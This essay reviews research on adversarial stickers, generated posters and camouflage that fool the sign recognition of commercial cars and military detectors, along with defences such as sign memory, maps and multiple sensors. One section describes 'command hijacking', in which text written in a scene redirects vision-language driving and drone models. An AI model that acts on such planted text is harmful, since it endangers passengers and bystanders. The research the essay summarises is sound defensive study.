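The attacker Comiter describes wants to make cars crash and reconnaissance drones overlook their targets. Fooling a network in isolation is not enough to do either. A few groups have tested stickers and posters against cars on sale to the public, and defence researchers have tried to work out which attacks would still work outside the laboratory.

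### Stickers against cars on sale

For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four model year 2023 or 2024 cars from popular US brands. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, with one doing both, so the team had five functions to attack.

The team used three published sticker attacks, including the one Eykholt and colleagues had designed for detectors. Every pattern was meant to hide a sign from the car. Nobody outside the manufacturers has access to the cars' software, so the team computed each pattern against two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and hoped it would transfer to the cars. For each of the 30 combinations of three attacks, two detectors and five functions, they drove past the sign three times at 5 miles an hour, on the roof of a car park on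 sunny afternoons.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the stickers had no effect. In the other two, they hid the sign on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6% when transferring them between academic detectors. The attack with the best published transfer rate, 89.8%, didn't work on any of the cars.

Both successes were against one car's stop sign recognition. The other four patterns failed against it, and all six failed against the same car's speed limit recognition. This makes the low average less reassuring, because an attacker who owns this car model could try all six patterns in a car park and keep the two that work.

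The two percentages also measure different things, since the academic figure mostly counts video frames and the figure for the cars counts whole drives. The team had to rebuild all three attacks because nobody had published the code, but bad copies probably don't explain the gap. Against the original target networks, the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the published ones or better. But three slow runs per combination can't rule out an attack that works one time in five.

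Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. The estimate is generous because it assumes that all models of a brand use the same system. It also counts the sales of five brands, although the team tested cars from only four and named five models to keep the manufacturers anonymous. If the untested brand is Toyota, the share drops to about 19%.

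Nobody in this study tried what Comiter describes, which is turning one sign into another. The team left that to future work.

### A car that stores what it has seen

A car that misses a sign in one frame can still detect it in the next. To find out how the cars use detections across frames, the team parked each one, held up a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Ordinary tracking software drops an object within about three seconds of last detecting it. Three of the four cars kept the sign on record every time and cleared it only after passing the place where it had stood.

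This makes hiding a sign much harder. Suppose that a car gets $k$ separate looks at a sign, that a sticker fools look $i$ with probability $p_i$, and that one correct look is enough to store the sign. If the looks are independent, then

$$P(\text{hidden})=\prod_{i=1}^{k}p_i, \qquad P(\text{fake sign accepted})=1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i)$$

A sticker that fools each of a car's 20 looks with probability 0.9 hides the sign on all 20 with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. A fake sign only has to fool the car once, so even if it fools each look with probability 0.1, it succeeds over 20 looks with probability $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%.

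The results depend heavily on the number of looks, which only the manufacturers know. The team calculates it as $d/(vt)$, where $d$ is the distance over which the car can see the sign, $v$ is the car's speed and $t$ is the minimum time a sign must be in view to be stored. At 30 miles an hour and a distance of 30 metres, the car gets about 22 looks if $t$ is 0.1 seconds. The experiments show only that $t$ is at most one second, and at one second the car would get about two looks. With two looks, the same sticker hides the sign 81% of the time and the same fake succeeds 19% of the time.

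Independence is also a strong assumption. The sticker, the light and the network stay the same from one look to the next, so a pattern that causes an error on one look will probably cause errors on many of the others. If all the looks were right or wrong together, memory would make no difference.

With these cautions, Wang and colleagues recalculated the success of the three attacks, this time giving the attacker full access to the detector. They averaged over several driving speeds and values of $t$.

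| Attack on a stop sign | Share of frames in which it hides the sign | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' stickers | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB (2019) | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE (2022) | 47.5% | 5.2% |

SIB also includes a fake stop sign. It fooled the detector in only about a third as many frames as the hiding attack did, but its estimated success rate against a car with memory is 87.6%.

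Memory can't fully explain why the commercial cars resisted the attacks, though, since the one car without it never missed a stop sign and the car that missed some had it. Transfer attacks often fail because the target network differs from the one the attacker used, and that difference may explain as much of the result as memory does.

Memory can still protect a car whose network has no concept of a stop sign, because the engineers who programmed the car have that concept and built in a small part of it, the fact that signs stay where they are. Comiter had expected hand-built parts like this to help less than they seem to here.

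### Posters that only a car takes for a sign

If fakes are the easier attack, they should work better on real cars, and in one study they did. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make posters that resemble street art or an advertising logo. A search program steered the generator towards pictures that a detector identifies as a particular sign, and away from pictures that contain the sign's actual wording.

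The team drove two commercial cars past posters meant to be taken for a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign, ten times for each arrangement. The car's display showed the false sign in 97% of the runs. They moved the car away after every run so that a sign the car had stored couldn't be counted again.

This is probably the best evidence from real cars for Comiter's claim that people and machines rely on different cues. When 121 people looked at pictures of such posters, only 21% thought they showed a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. The posters did stand out, however, since only 41% of people thought they were likely to see such an image in daily life.

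Ma and colleagues also asked the generator for stop signs with one property missing. When the text was missing, people recognised 19% of the pictures as stop signs, while detectors recognised 82%. When the octagonal shape was missing, people recognised 35% and detectors 62%. The team concludes that people rely mainly on the word, and detectors on shape and colour.

This seems to conflict with the idea that drivers recognise a vandalised sign by its outline and colour. But people may reasonably doubt that a red octagon with no lettering is a genuine stop sign, and a driver would probably still stop for one at a junction. The preference is also less clear than the team suggests, since the detectors still accepted 54% of the pictures when the generator left out all the listed properties.

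In the real tests, an experimenter only watched the dashboard display, and a false sign there doesn't mean the car would crash. To see what a car might do, the team ran ten trials in a driving simulator. The simulated car stopped for the fake stop sign every time, but never for three older kinds of fake, which its detector registered only at close range. The real tests covered only two cars and two kinds of sign, so the 97% shouldn't be compared directly with the 6.67% for hiding attacks on other cars.

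Filtering out suspicious patches didn't work well. One filter lowered the posters' success to 44%, but it also lowered detection of real signs to 4%. Another left 97% of real signs detectable, but the posters still succeeded 83% of the time.

### Instructions written in the scene

Some experimental driving and flying systems use a vision-language model to interpret the scene and choose what to do next. They have a version of the weakness that let a written word change CLIP's label, but here the word can change how the vehicle moves. *CHAI* (2025) calls this threat command hijacking.

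*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested a driving model on edited photographs of real streets. In one scene, the wording of an advertisement led the model to turn right. In another, the user had told the model to drive forward, and it continued past a "Road Closed" sign. In a third case, a drone had to choose a rooftop for an emergency landing, and text in the scene conflicted with the people visible there.

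Telling the model to ignore all writing would fix the first mistake but cause the second, because road signs are writing too. The researchers instead added a step that judges whether text is relevant to the task and fits the rest of the scene. With this step, the model ignored the advertisement and the drone chose a safe roof. A few cases can't show how often the mistake occurs or how often the added step corrects it. But the step checks for part of a person's concept of a sign, namely that only some of the writing in a street is addressed to drivers.

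### Has an altered sign caused a crash?

There seems to be no public record of a crash that investigators have traced to a sign altered to fool a car. The nearest thing is a 2020 demonstration in which researchers at the security company McAfee used a short strip of black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. A 2016 Tesla registered a limit of 85 and began to speed up, and the driver braked. Mobileye, which made the camera system, objected that a person could also misread the sign. Newer versions of the camera didn't make the mistake.

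The lack of known crashes is only weak evidence of safety. In most cars, sign recognition just informs the driver, who can see the road. To trace a collision to an altered sign, investigators would have to suspect the sign, find the pattern still on it and test it on the same software.

Attackers have simpler methods too. In 1996, three teenagers died at a junction in Florida where somebody had pulled down the stop sign. Drivers' concept of a stop sign couldn't help them when there was no sign to see. Somebody who only wants to cause a crash can remove a sign without a printer or any knowledge of neural networks. Stickers or posters make more sense for an attacker who wants to affect automated cars without other drivers noticing.

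### An opponent who reads the test results

Few people want to crash a stranger's car, but in war the other side always wants the system to fail. Test accuracy is then a poor guide, even if nobody computes a perturbation. Let $q_c$ be the share of targets that appear in condition $c$, and let $a_c$ be the detector's accuracy in that condition. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=\sum_c q_c\,a_c$$

Suppose 80% of the tanks in a test set stand in the open, where a detector finds 99% of them. Another 15% are under trees, where it finds 90%, and 5% are under a certain kind of netting, where it finds 20%, so its overall accuracy is 93.7%. If an enemy discovers the weakness and puts every tank under that netting, accuracy falls to 20% although the detector hasn't changed. The test correctly measured the accuracy in each condition, $a_c$, but the enemy chooses the share of tanks in each condition, $q_c$. The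 enemy can also invent a condition that the test never included.

Comiter adds several military reasons to expect this. Armies lose equipment, and an enemy that captures a drone gets a copy of its network to attack at leisure. Good military datasets are expensive, so different services will probably share them, and a weakness in one dataset could affect many systems. An enemy may also save a working attack for an important moment, so months of good performance don't show that a system is safe.

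Fooling an image recognition system can take little skill. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, tells a well-known story about this in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a detector on Marines walking around. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted the whole way, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The detector missed all eight.

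A human guard would surely have noticed giggling from a cardboard box. Knowing that people can somersault or fit inside boxes is the kind of knowledge Comiter says networks lack. However, this is an anecdote about one prototype with six days of training data, and nobody has published the test conditions. The engineers could presumably have added somersaults and boxes to the training set afterward, and the Marines would then have needed a different way to avoid detection.

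### RAND's experiments

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Defense, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk than academic papers imply. They imagined one side searching for a valuable enemy vehicle with aerial cameras, radar and intercepted communications.

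Keeping the network secret gave the side using it little protection. On small photographs, an attacker with full knowledge of a simple network cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%, and an attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data still cut it to 18%. Making the attack work on physical objects was harder. The team computed colourful patches against three detectors, fixed them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. The patches had lowered detection almost to zero on digital images, but on the real Jeep they disrupted the detectors only below about 100 feet. Above that, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. At military surveillance distances, a patch might have to be as big as a football field to work.

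A moving vehicle also has to stay hidden in every frame. Suppose a patch works in 99% of frames and the video runs at 30 frames a second. If errors are independent, the detector finds the vehicle on average once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. The same calculation applies to a stop sign with stickers on it. In both cases independence is doubtful, because a patch that works from one angle will probably keep working until the angle changes.

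Cruder methods reduced performance more in some tests. When the team simulated small metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images, the detector's score fell from 57 to 32 on a standard scale. Retraining the detector on such images raised its score to 56. In a separate test on speech, a computed perturbation lowered the accuracy of a program that identifies speakers from 82% to 70%, while reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32%.

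Zhang and colleagues tested detectors that are now several years old, and their result for the Jeep may not hold for every camera and patch. More importantly, they studied only hiding and left decoys for later work. The stored-sign calculation implies that hiding an object is harder than creating a decoy, so their reassuring result doesn't extend to decoys.

### Tyres, wooden rocket launchers and inflatable tanks

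In 2023, satellite photographs showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid over their wings. Many observers first thought the tyres were crude armour against small drones, and a NATO official gave CNN the same explanation. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the tyres make it hard for image recognition to pick out an aircraft. The Russian government doesn't seem to have explained the tyres, and no public test shows whether they have ever saved a bomber from a missile that finds its target by matching images.

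The tyres didn't hide the aircraft from people. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian airfields with small drones launched from lorries, and the footage it released shows tyres on some of the aircraft under attack. According to the service, pilots flew the drones remotely with some automated assistance, so the raid is weak evidence of how a fully automatic system would have performed.

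The war in Ukraine also shows that contested conditions can favour machines. Both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, which makes it hard for the pilot to keep control. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported in 2025 that automated guidance had raised the share of drones reaching their targets from between 10% and 20% to between 70% and 80%. These are rough wartime figures, not results from a controlled trial. In many such systems, a pilot picks the target and the software only has to follow it for the last few hundred metres, which is much easier than identifying it. Still, Comiter assumes that the opponent attacks recognition, whereas in Ukraine the opponent often attacks the connection to the person who has the concepts.

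People fall for decoys too. In 2022, the *Washington Post* reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of American rocket launchers and that Russian forces had fired at least ten cruise missiles at them. Russian drone operators had seen the decoys on video and passed on the copies' positions.

Comiter's example of the inflatable tanks comes from the story of an army group that the Allies invented in 1944 to make Germany expect a landing at Calais. He cites a popular history website, but historians tell the story rather differently. Roger Hesketh, who helped run the deception and then wrote its official history, compared the Allied plan with captured German records and gave most of the credit to double agents. The Allies also produced fake radio traffic. The dummies in southern England were mostly landing craft, and few German aircraft got through to photograph them. The inflatable tanks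 are better known from an American unit that used them in France after the landings.

So German intelligence erred mainly because it believed false reports from agents it trusted, and pattern matching had little to do with it. The wooden rocket launchers illustrate Comiter's point better. The Russian operators knew what a rocket launcher was, but they couldn't tell from a grainy video whether this one was made of steel.

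A wooden launcher has to look like a launcher, but the street-art posters didn't look like speed limit signs to most people. An army that relies on human analysts mostly has to worry about good copies, while automatic recognition is vulnerable to both kinds of fake.

### What the safeguards need

Memory helps only if the car reads the sign correctly at least once, so the looks must differ enough for the attack to fail in some of them. Memory also makes fakes more dangerous. Requiring several looks to agree before the car stores a sign would reduce that danger, but the car would then miss more real signs. If the car in the 20-look example needs five looks to agree, the fake's chance of success drops from 88% to about 4%, and the sticker's chance of hiding a real sign rises from 12% to about 96%.

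Maps could help with both. If a car's map shows a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop even if it detects none, and it can treat a 5 km/h limit on a motorway as doubtful. This requires a current map and an accurate position for the car. Roadworks are a problem because genuine temporary signs, like fake ones, are missing from the map. Wang and colleagues looked at the websites and manuals of 13 brands with sign recognition, and for 12 of them found no mention of any source besides the camera. A map couldn't have helped the cars in their experiment, because the test signs stood on a car park roof where no map would show them.

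Other sensors help if they fail for different reasons. A printed pattern that fools a camera doesn't affect a radar. If three sensors are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If an attacker makes one of them wrong every time, the vote is wrong 19% of the time, which is worse than one working sensor alone. For some tasks, other sensors can't check the camera. Radar, for example, can detect a metal plate on a post but can't read the number on it.

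Zhang and colleagues examined a 2018 crash in which a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Nobody had attacked the car, and the crash happened despite its camera, radar and laser scanner. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, the car's software changed its label for her at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path, although that prediction didn't require identifying her. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changes, and according to the US accident investigators, the new version would have avoided the collision.

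The car also had an operator in the driver's seat as a safeguard, but investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. Someone who monitors a system that is nearly always right soon stops paying attention, and even an attentive driver needs time to react.

Human checks also have a gap when the aim is to hide something. In RAND's scenario, analysts review each detection before anyone acts on it. They can catch a decoy if they have information beyond the picture that fooled the system, but they never see the pictures in which the system missed a vehicle. To find such misses, people would have to search a sample of the images in which the system detected nothing, and the scenario assumes there are only enough analysts for a small percentage of the feeds.
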